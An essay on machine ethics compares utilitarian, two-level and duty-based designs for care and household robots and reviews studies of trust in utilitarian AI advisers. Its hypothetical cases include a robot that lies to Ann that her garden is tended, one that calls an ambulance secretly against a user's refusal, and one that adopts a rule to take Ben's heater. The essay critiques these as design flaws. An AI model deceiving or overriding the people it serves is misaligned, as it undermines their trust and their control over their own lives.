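Della Foresta (2020) argues in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics* that consequentialism is the most plausible basis for a machine's ethics. A program can calculate which action has the best consequences, and it can do so more reliably and impartially than a person. Consequentialism also has only one standard, so its demands never conflict. Della Foresta's main complaint about a Kantian ethics of duty is that it has no way to decide which rule comes first when rules conflict. A machine in that position might stop working, or carry on as if nothing were wrong.

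He illustrates his view with two driverless cars that can communicate. Car A has five people in it and car B has one. A third vehicle, with a human driver, is about to hit car A on a crowded motorway.

| Choice | People affected | People harmed |
|---|---|---|
| A holds its course | more than 5 | more than 5 |
| A brakes or accelerates hard | more than 5 | more than 5 |
| B drives off the road to make room for A | 6 or more | 1 or more |

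Della Foresta thinks both cars are obliged to take the third option. If car B always protected its own passenger, car A could choose only between the first two options.

The passenger in car B is in much the same position as the healthy man in Grau's example. The third vehicle was not about to hit car B, and the passenger has not agreed to die for the people in car A. Della Foresta presents the case as a merit of consequentialism and does not discuss whether the passenger has a right to object. He shows that the machine would be consistent, but it could be consistent and still be unjust.

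His point about conflicting rules also doesn't show that consequentialism is the only theory that can give a machine an answer. If a designer ranks the rules, as Asimov did with his laws, the machine can follow the higher one whenever two conflict, without adding anything up. Ranking has faults of its own, however, since a trivial breach of the first rule would outweigh a disaster under the second.

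Della Foresta also responds to the objection that a consequentialist machine would have to know everything. He says it only has to be at least as ethical as a person, and could use shortcuts such as giving priority to effects in its immediate surroundings. This priority would reduce calculation but weaken the impartiality he counts among the theory's merits, because people far away would count for less.

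None of this means that a robot that follows rules would be safe. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* argues that giving AI systems a morality based on duties is "no royal road to safe AI" and that such systems might create risks of their own.

### What if nobody wants the operation?

The essay on Reducing Suffering answers the organ case with preference utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy people's preferences instead of increasing their pleasure. Critics say that a utilitarian machine would kill people for their organs or set up a dictatorship, and that nobody wants that. The essay replies that if nobody wants it, a machine that satisfies preferences won't do it. If people want machines to respect rights, such a machine would act as if it respected them.

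But the five patients do want the operation. Suppose each of them has a preference of strength 100 for living, and so does the healthy man. The preferences for the operation then outweigh his by 400. In a city of 100,000 people who each object with a strength of 0.01, the objections add up to 1,000 and the man is safe. In a village of 1,000 people who object just as strongly, they add up to 10, and the machine operates. The man is spared only if enough neighbours object, which doesn't seem to be the right reason for sparing him.

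A second utilitarian answer is that robots that respect rights will do more good in the long run, because people would fear robots that don't. A hospital that treats 100,000 patients a year and kills one of them for organs that save five others would gain four lives. If 1% of its patients then stayed away out of fear, and 1% of those died for lack of treatment, it would lose ten lives. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) provides some evidence for this fear, finding that people distrust moral advisers who reason as utilitarians.

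Robots will also make mistakes. Suppose that in one emergency out of 10,000, sacrificing one person would save five. A robot recognises 99% of these cases, but it also wrongly identifies 1% of other emergencies as such cases. In 10,000 emergencies, it will probably find the real case and about 100 false ones. Acting on the real one saves four lives on balance, but acting on each false one kills somebody without saving anyone, so about 96 more people die than if the robot never sacrificed anyone. To break even, it would have to make no more than about one false identification in 2,500 emergencies.

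This argument suits robots better than people, because a designer chooses a program for thousands of machines and can't decide each case as it arises. It also gives utilitarians a reason to support the limits that Grau wants. But if a robot hardly ever made mistakes and nobody ever found out what it had done, the argument would no longer protect the healthy man. A defender of rights will object that his protection shouldn't depend on the robot's error rate.

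The essay on Reducing Suffering raises a problem for anyone who turns this policy into a separate theory. It argues that if the right rules are the ones with the best results, the only rule an agent needs is "do whatever has the best results". This would be correct for an agent that never made mistakes, but a fallible robot that tries to follow the rule will do whatever it *calculates* to be best, which loses 96 lives in the example above. The essay accepts that any intelligent consequentialist would adopt simpler rules, since even a superintelligent robot couldn't calculate every consequence.

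### A robot with rules and a calculator

The philosopher R. M. Hare developed a similar theory, called two-level utilitarianism. On the first level, people follow established moral rules without calculating. On the second, they think critically about cases the rules do not settle and choose whatever brings the most happiness. Hare justified the rules by their good results, so the theory is utilitarian on both levels.

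Bauer (2020), in *Expanding Nallur's Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, recommends this structure for machines, as he had first done in 2018. His agent would work like this:

1. It looks for a rule that fits the situation, either a general one or one written for its particular job.
2. If its rules don't determine what to do, and it has enough time and information, it calculates which action would produce the most happiness.
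3. It uses the result to build further rules for the future.

Bauer argues that such an agent would have some of the advantages of a virtuous one. A virtue such as honesty is a settled tendency to act a certain way in certain conditions, and a well-learned rule has much the same form.

The order of the steps matters. Bauer's robot checks its rules before it calculates, whereas the machine Lucas and Comstock proposed in 2015 would calculate first and fall back on rules only if it ran out of time. In the case of the five patients, a robot of Bauer's type with the rule "never kill an innocent person" would reject the operation without calculating. A robot that calculated first might give the operation a score of +130. Lucas and Comstock have a different safeguard, which is to look for actions that make some people happier without making anyone unhappy. That would rule out the operation, but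 also vacuuming whenever the noise slightly annoyed somebody.

Bauer's agent protects people only as well as its rules do. If it had a second rule, "save lives when you can", the two rules would conflict over the five patients, and the agent might decide by calculating welfare after all. The third step can also make a mistake permanent. Suppose a household robot has no rule about borrowing. One cold night it calculates that moving Ben's own heater to Ann's room would lower his welfare by 3 and raise hers by 8, and it adopts the rule "move heaters to the person who feels the cold most". Ben would then lose his heater every cold night. A designer could prevent this by having a person approve each new rule.

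Hooker, a philosopher who defends rule-based consequentialism, warned that people would lose confidence in a system of rules if agents settled conflicts between the rules by calculating. Bauer doubts that this matters for machines, because they have no confidence to lose. But Ben may stop trusting a robot that keeps its promises only until two of them conflict.

Serafimova (2022), in *Moral Challenges for Bauer's Project of a Two-level Utilitarian AMA*, criticises both Bauer's design and a rival one by Howard and Muntean, which learns virtue from examples. She argues that the complicated relationship between human thinking and moral reasoning creates serious problems for both. She is particularly concerned about the analogy between human morality and its replication in a machine. Bauer's comparison of rules with virtues shows what may go wrong, since a machine could store a rule against lying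 without noticing, as an honest person would, when a true statement will mislead, or feeling uneasy about making it.

Hare's division may also suit people better than robots. He imagined two extremes, an "archangel" who could do all moral thinking by calculation and someone who relied entirely on intuitive rules. Real people need rules because they are slow and biased. *Decision Procedures for Artificial Moral Agents*, a workshop paper, argues that how an agent should make decisions depends on its abilities, so some machines should decide differently from people. A robot that calculates quickly but often misreads what is happening around it might need fewer rules to save time but more rules to protect people from its mistakes.

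### Which utilitarianism?

Everything so far has assumed that designers know what a utilitarian robot would add up. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Which consequentialism?*, argue that they don't, because consequentialism has many "free variables" on which people's intuitions conflict. *Moral divergence*, a LessWrong summary of their paper, lists several. Utilitarians disagree about how much each kind of pleasure or pain is worth and what counts as a preference. They also disagree about whether a preference has to be satisfied or the person only has to feel that it has been, and whether to maximise total or average welfare.

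One of these choices could affect a household robot that only has time to look after Ann's garden or read to Ben. Ann has moved permanently to a nursing home and will never see the garden again, but she wants the robot to look after it. Being read to is worth 4 to Ben, and having her wish fulfilled is worth 6 to Ann. She believes whatever the robot tells her.

| What the robot counts | Tend the garden | Read to Ben and tell Ann the garden is fine |
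|---|---|---|
| Whether Ann's wish comes true | 6 | 4 |
| Whether Ann feels that it has | 6 | 6 + 4 = 10 |

The first version requires the robot to go into the garden, while the second requires it to read to Ben and lie to Ann. Both are utilitarian, so a designer who asked only for "a utilitarian robot" could get either.

Maximising total welfare and maximising average welfare lead to the same choices when the number of people is fixed, but they can lead to different choices when it changes. Suppose two housemates have a welfare of 8 each, and a lonely friend with a welfare of 2 wants to visit. The visit would raise his welfare to 5 and leave theirs unchanged. If the robot totals the welfare of everyone in the house, the visit raises the total from 16 to 21, so the robot lets him in. If it averages their welfare, the visit lowers the average from 8 to 7, so the robot turns him away. If it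 includes the friend in the average even when he is outside, the visit raises the average from 6 to 7, so the robot lets him in.

People who hold different versions of consequentialism recommend roughly similar actions, but according to LessWrong, Shulman and colleagues think this agreement is misleading about how much the differences matter. Much research in psychology suggests that people reach moral verdicts by intuition and find the reasons afterwards. A human utilitarian who is about to steal a stranger's organs will probably feel horrified and look for a flaw in the argument. A machine that has only the theory would lack any intuition its designers forgot to include. Shulman and colleagues conclude that machine ethics must draw on moral psychology. They are also wary of letting machines learn morality from examples, since a machine may generalise from them wrongly.

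### How often would this happen in a kitchen?

The first Utilibot would count only its user's welfare, so it could never sacrifice one person for another in its calculations. When it weighed the risk of a fall against a clean floor, the same person would bear the risk and enjoy the floor. Rawls accepted that kind of trade when people make it for themselves. The user could still object to the robot making it for them, but that would be an objection to paternalism.

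Many of the robot's decisions might not count as moral reasoning. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2019), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, use the term "artificial moral agent" only for machines whose moral reasoning is meant to go beyond decisions about safety and security. Checking for gas after making tea and waiting until the kitchen is empty before mopping are safety decisions. A utilitarian, a follower of Kant and an ordinary careful person would all want the robot to do both.

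The third version, planned for two users, would be the first to face conflicts between people. Most would be small and might even out over time. If the robot vacuums during Ben's nap today and during Ann's favourite programme tomorrow, each of them puts up with a little noise and gets a clean house. But suppose Ben works nights and sleeps in the mornings, and Ann likes the floors done before lunch. Vacuuming each morning raises her welfare by 1.2 and lowers his by 1, for a daily total of +0.2. After a year Ann has gained 438 and Ben has lost 365. Rawls's complaint applies here too, although no single morning's vacuuming would seem to violate anyone's rights. The robot might solve the problem by finding a better time to vacuum, or by limiting how far it lets one person fall behind for the other's benefit.

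Emergencies with two victims would be more serious and much rarer. If Ann and Ben both collapsed and the robot had one oxygen mask, it would face a choice like the one between Del and the girl, where helping one person means failing to help the other. It is hard to imagine a robot that mops and makes tea facing a choice like the doctor's, in which it would harm one person to help others. Such a choice is easier to imagine for a driverless car, or for a robot that controls medicines in a nursing home.

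Rare cases still add up when a company sells many robots. If one household in 10,000 had a serious conflict of this kind each year, a million robots would face about 100 a year, and every robot would follow whatever policy its designers had chosen beforehand.

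## Would people accept a robot that maximises their welfare?

A robot that serves one person can never sacrifice its user for anybody else, but the two can still come into conflict over the user's own good. For example, a woman with tightness in her chest might insist that it's only indigestion and tell the Utilibot not to call an ambulance. Cloos gives the robot an action for contacting the emergency services and writes that it "should not miss an opportunity to act to preserve life", but he doesn't discuss what it should do if the user objects.

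### What her refusal is worth in points

His design implies an answer. Suppose the robot puts the probability of a heart attack at 20%, and the outcomes have these invented values:

| Action | Heart attack (0.2) | No heart attack (0.8) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 100 | 980 | 804 |
| Don't call | −700 | 1000 | 660 |

The robot calls despite the woman's refusal. Its calculation leaves her refusal out because the utilities come from vital signs, and being ignored barely changes her blood pressure.

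Her refusal could be evidence against a heart attack, since people with indigestion do say they have it. But Cloos notes that many people mistake a heart attack for indigestion or heartburn, so her explanation should lower the probability only a little. Even if it halved the probability to 10%, calling would still score higher, at 892 to 830. With these values, the robot calls whenever the probability is above about 2.4%.

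Version 2.0 of the Utilibot would count pleasure and pain, so it would count her anger. A user who shouted would then have more influence than one who objected quietly. The robot could also reduce her displeasure by calling in secret, which would disregard her wishes even more.

A designer could add a penalty, say 200 points, for acting against a refusal. The robot would then respect her refusal when the probability of a heart attack is below about 27% and override it above that. It would therefore override her when she is most likely to be ill, whereas a competent adult in a hospital can refuse treatment even if she will die without it. Banning the robot from calling for help against her wishes would protect that right at any probability, but she might die if she had mistaken a heart attack for indigestion.

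### For and against overriding her

John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force him to do anything. But if a man is about to step onto a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, Mill thought anyone may pull him back, because he wants to cross the river and doesn't want to fall into it. Once he knows the danger, Mill thought he should decide for himself, unless he is a child or in no state to think.

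On this view, the robot should first tell the woman that her pain may be a heart attack and that people often confuse the two. The bridge argument supports calling for help if she collapses before the robot can explain, but not if she understands and still says no.

Another argument for calling the paramedics is that she can still send them away, perhaps after they have examined her and told her more than the robot could. If she is having a heart attack and nobody comes, she may not get another chance to decide.

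But she may know something that the robot doesn't. Her cardiologist may have investigated the same pain last month and found acid reflux. She may have terminal cancer and have decided long ago to die at home. In a country where patients pay for ambulances, she may be unable to afford a false alarm. At a probability of 20%, four out of five such calls would be false alarms.

People may also stop using a robot that overrides their refusals. Suppose 100,000 users have 1,000 heart attacks a year between them, the robot's call saves one patient in ten, and patients refuse the call in 5% of the attacks. A robot that respects refusals saves 95 people and one that overrides them saves 100. But if 5% of users take off their monitors in response, the second robot also saves only 95. If more than 5% do, it saves fewer people than the first. A utilitarian might therefore prefer a robot that accepts refusals,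 even if each override, taken alone, would do good.

In a footnote on VIKI, Grau says he thinks complaints about paternalism are justified, mainly because paternalists often have other interests at heart. That reason hardly fits a household robot, which has no selfish motives, though its manufacturer may set its values so that it calls needless ambulances rather than risk a lawsuit. Grau adds that paternalists don't in fact know best. This objection applies more strongly to the robot, because it has only a few readings from a wearable monitor, while the person it looks after has a lifetime's experience of her own body.

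If Grau is right, a robot that meant well and judged well would offend much less than most human paternalists. Some of the offence would probably remain, because the woman could still complain that her decision about her own body had been given no weight.

### How EthEl's principle was learned

The Andersons designed their alternative, the care robot EthEl, to handle refusals. They and Armen began with a common problem in medical ethics, which is whether a health worker should accept a competent adult's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. They considered three duties: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy.

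A patient's refusal of treatment is fully autonomous, in the sense borrowed from medical ethics, if the patient means it and understands both the illness and the likely result of going untreated. It must also be free enough from outside pressures, such as lack of money, and from inner ones, such as pain, medication or irrational fear. The woman who mistakes a heart attack for indigestion doesn't understand her condition, so her refusal isn't fully autonomous. If she refuses because she can't pay, her refusal isn't free enough from outside pressure. The refusal of the woman with terminal cancer who has thought about her decision for months is probably fully autonomous.

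The researchers scored each action on each duty, from +2 for fully satisfying it to −2 for seriously violating it. Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic out of an irrational fear. The figures here are illustrative.

| Action | Avoid harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept the refusal | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Difference | +2 | +4 | −2 |

A program then looked for a rule that says which differences make one action better than another. The team gave it four cases in which they believed ethicists agreed on the right answer, and the same four with the answers reversed as wrong examples. The program started with the rule that every action is better than every other, which fits all eight examples. It then added minimum differences as conditions until the rule fitted all four right examples and none of the reversed ones.

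The resulting rule was that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit.

The team counted 18 possible cases of this kind. This matches 2 × 3 × 3, because the refusal is either fully autonomous or not, and accepting it causes no, some or severe harm and no, some or severe loss of benefit. Under the principle, the worker should try again in 7 of these cases and accept the refusal in 11. The team reports that the principle gave the right answer in all 14 cases that the program hadn't seen. This was a limited test, because the 14 cases were combinations of the same few levels. The team also assumed that ethicists agreed on the answers, which it took from a discussion of similar cases in one book.

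### Remind, accept or notify

EthEl applies the principle to medication, but instead of trying again, it can tell a doctor or another overseer that the patient has refused. The overseer enters when the patient should take the medicine, the most harm that missing it could do and how many hours that harm would take, and the most good the medicine could do and how many hours it would take to lose that good. As time passes, the robot raises the levels of harm and lost benefit. It issues a reminder once reminding becomes better than leaving the patient alone. If the patient refuses, it accepts the refusal until the levels are high enough to justify notifying the overseer. Reminding too often or notifying too early would violate the patient's autonomy.

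Suppose a patient refuses three medicines at 8 a.m. The overseer's entries are invented, with 1 meaning "some" and 2 meaning "considerable". Suppose also that the levels rise steadily, that harm counts once it reaches 1, and that a loss of benefit is severe once it reaches 2.

| Medicine | Overseer's entry | Level rises by | EthEl notifies at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-rhythm tablet | considerable harm within 8 hours | 0.25 an hour | noon |
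| Tablet for stiff joints | no harm, considerable benefit lost within 6 hours | 0.33 an hour | 2 p.m. |
| Vitamin | no harm, some benefit lost within 24 hours | 0.04 an hour | never |

If the overseer had entered "some" harm for the heart tablet, the robot would have waited until 4 p.m. The decision again depends on a number someone chose beforehand, although here that person is a doctor who knows the drug and the patient.

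None of the five entries concerns the patient's reasons for refusing. In Scientific American, the Andersons also leave out the principle's condition that the refusal isn't fully autonomous. They say the robot should challenge a decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare, and they assume the patient is a competent adult. So EthEl would report a man who has carefully decided to stop a drug because it makes him dizzy, just as it would report one who is confused about what the drug is for.

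This is less harsh because the robot challenges the patient only with reminders and an email to the doctor, and never forces anybody to swallow a pill. The doctor can also ring the patient and ask why. The team put the principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot that could find the patient, bring the medicine, talk about it and send the email.

The assumption of competence is harder to defend in the homes where people would want such a robot. According to Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over have mild cognitive impairment, a decline in thinking and memory beyond normal ageing. Someone with this condition may forget a tablet on Monday and have a good reason for refusing it on Tuesday. EthEl can't distinguish between the two, and the Utilibot couldn't either.

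The Nao program was preliminary work for a more general system called GenEth, according to *EthEl*, a page by Franz Inc., the company whose programming language the researchers used. A later robot had seven duties. In one situation from Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, it chooses among six actions. The table leaves out three of the duties (avoiding harm, not leaving the patient without company and preventing immobility) because they score 0 for every action. The last column isn't part of the robot's method.

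| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for use | Do good | Respect autonomy | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Remind | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Engage the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Adding up the duties leaves charging, reminding and looking for a task tied. The robot, following its learned principle, chooses the reminder. A sum that gave commitments slightly more weight than the other duties would lead to the same choice, but somebody would have to know that weighting in advance, and the Andersons wanted to learn such priorities from cases. Notifying somebody counts here as a greater intrusion on the patient's autonomy (−2) than warning the patient (−1).

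### Why the Andersons gave up act utilitarianism

Jeremy had settled the Andersons' dispute over the television remote with a single sum of pleasure. The Andersons dropped this method because it could sacrifice one person to the majority and had trouble with justice. They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who in 1930 described several duties, each of which a stronger one can override. Ross had no method for deciding which duty is stronger, and the Andersons hoped that learning from agreed cases would supply one.

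Neither objection applies much to a patient refusing a tablet, because only one person is involved and nobody is arguing about what she deserves. EthEl's advantage over a robot that counts only health is that it includes autonomy in its calculation.

A utilitarian could put it there too. Suppose a robot gains 3 points for each level of harm it prevents and 1 point for each level of benefit it preserves. It loses 1.5 points for challenging a refusal that isn't fully autonomous and 9 points for challenging one that is. Preventing any harm gains at least 3 points, which is enough to justify challenging the first kind of refusal. Preventing a severe loss of benefit gains 2 points, which is also enough, but preventing a moderate loss gains only 1, which isn't. Preventing the most severe harm and the most severe loss of benefit together gains 3 × 2 + 2 = 8 points, so the robot never challenges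 a fully autonomous refusal. This scoring gives the same answer as the learned principle in all 18 cases.

The sum and the learned principle would give different answers if the designers extended the scale. If death counted as harm of level 5, preventing it would be worth 15 points, and the sum would favour overriding the woman with terminal cancer. The learned principle would not, because under it no amount of harm outweighs a fully autonomous refusal.

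The Andersons restrict such robots to narrow areas in which ethicists mostly agree, and think machines shouldn't decide by themselves where ethicists disagree. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) add that people agree more readily on how machines should treat them than on how people should treat each other. That may be true of the principle that a competent adult can refuse help, but agreement on the principle doesn't help a robot with the much harder task of deciding whether a frightened woman in pain is competent at that moment.

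### What people expect of a machine

Psychologists have tested whether people want machines to calculate like this, mostly with stories about killing one person to save several. In 2015 Bertram Malle and colleagues published two online experiments with 316 participants in total. In the scenario, a runaway train was about to kill four miners, and either a repairman or an advanced robot could send it onto a side track where it would kill one. Participants expected the robot, more than the man, to sacrifice the one miner, and they blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing. They blamed the man more for diverting the train than for letting it run on, even though they generally thought he was allowed to divert it.

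A year later Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published six online surveys about self-driving cars, with 1,928 participants. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. People approved of such cars for others but did not want to buy one for themselves and their families, and they opposed a law that would require them. They were only about a third as likely to say they would buy any self-driving car if the law were in place.

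These two results are compatible, because people can expect a machine to be utilitarian without wanting to live with it. Myers and Everett came closer to testing whether people would want such a machine. They ran four studies in the United Kingdom, with 2,604 participants in total, on trust in advisers that help people with moral decisions.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers compared |
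|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,008 | Human and AI advisers on killing one person to save others, as a means or as a side effect |
| 2 | 1,030 | Human and AI advisers on killing one to save others, and on helping strangers rather than people close by |
| 3a | 189 | Three advisers who did or didn't change their advice when the details of a case changed |
| 3b | 377 | The same with a fourth adviser, who always gave the utilitarian answer |

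In the first two studies, each participant saw either two humans or two AI systems, one advising the utilitarian choice and the other advising against it. The stories included smothering a crying baby so that soldiers wouldn't find the people hiding with it, and redirecting poisonous gas from a room of several patients into a room with one person.

In study 2, participants trusted AI advisers about 0.29 standard deviations less than humans who gave the same advice, and utilitarian advisers about 0.42 standard deviations less than non-utilitarian ones. Both effects are modest. The published test statistics imply that the type of adviser accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust that the other factors leave unexplained, and the type of advice for about 12%.

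People naturally trust advisers who agree with them, so Myers and Everett also controlled for each participant's own opinion. The distrust of utilitarian advisers then disappeared in stories about helping strangers, but it remained in stories about killing one person to save others, where it was stronger towards human advisers than towards AI. Myers and Everett suggest that an AI could usefully raise options that a person would be embarrassed to mention.

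Participants were also more surprised when an AI gave advice that wasn't utilitarian. In study 3b, 48.5% picked the adviser who always gave the utilitarian answer as most likely to be an AI, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among four advisers. Participants most trusted the adviser who always refused to kill, even when the number of lives at stake rose from five to about 1,000.

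The participants rated their trust in imaginary advisers, and on average they put even the AI above the middle of the scale. These ratings may not predict whether they would follow the advice. In experiments published in 2026, people deferred to a chatbot's answers on everyday moral dilemmas, judging it one response at a time. Answers with good reasons persuaded them no more than answers without reasons, though bad reasons could put them off. Someone who says she distrusts a utilitarian machine might still follow its advice about her mother's care when she is tired.

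### From trolleys to kitchens

Most of these stories have little in common with household life. They involve strangers, certain outcomes and a death whatever happens, and the participants make one judgement and never meet the machine again. A household robot makes many small, uncertain decisions for people who remember its past behaviour. A robot that calls an ambulance also acts on its own decision, whereas an adviser leaves the decision to the person.

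In one story in study 2, an engineer has to choose between volunteering to build houses for a week and spending it with her mother, who is lonely and can't go out after an operation. In another, a father must decide whether to give his savings to a charity that prevents malaria or put them towards a guide dog for a child at his son's school. Across these two stories, 66.9% of answers favoured the person close by and 21.9% the greater good. This suggests that people would dislike a household robot that left its owner to help needier strangers, and it fits the reluctance to buy a self-sacrificing car.

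The adviser's role probably matters too. Myers and Everett describe earlier research in which people saw someone who put the general good before personal ties as a worse friend but a better political leader. A robot that makes tea and listens to its owner's troubles is more like a friend, while one that hands out medicines in a nursing home is more like a leader, and the residents might well want it to be impartial.

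The woman with chest pain raises a different issue, because overriding her refusal sacrifices nobody else. None of these experiments tested whether people would accept a robot that overrules them for their own good. Discussions with people who might use or work alongside care robots are more informative. Researchers in one European project held 21 focus groups with a total of 123 older people, family carers and professionals in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. They discussed cases where an older person and somebody else disagree over how a robot should be used.

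The participants preferred compromise, persuasion and negotiation. They also thought it mattered what the user and the provider might have agreed before the robot came into the home. Focus groups can't show how common such views are, and what people say in a discussion may differ from what they want during an emergency. But the participants' approach suits the problem better than a fixed penalty, because the robot can talk to its user before it has to choose.

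Companion robots already raise a mild version of the problem. ElliQ, a tabletop robot for older people, tracks its user's medicines and can notify a caregiver by itself if the user isn't feeling well. A user and her family could agree beforehand when it should notify the caregiver, and what it should do if she asks it not to.

Cloos's robot begins with a long medical questionnaire, and the designers could add a few questions about what the robot should do if the user refuses help. The woman might answer that it should tell her the risk, wait two minutes and ring her daughter, and that it should call an ambulance against her wishes only if she can no longer speak clearly. The robot could tell her that one person in five with her readings is having a heart attack, if that is its estimate, but it shouldn't exaggerate the figure to frighten her into agreeing.

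An agreement made in advance can still conflict with what she says later. She may agree in January that the robot should call for help even if she objects, then tell it in June not to call. If the robot always followed the agreement, she couldn't change her mind about her own treatment, but if it always followed her latest answer, the agreement would be useless in the emergency it was meant for. The Andersons' test would let her later refusal stand if the refusal was fully autonomous, but the robot would have to judge that within minutes, from her answers and a few vital signs.
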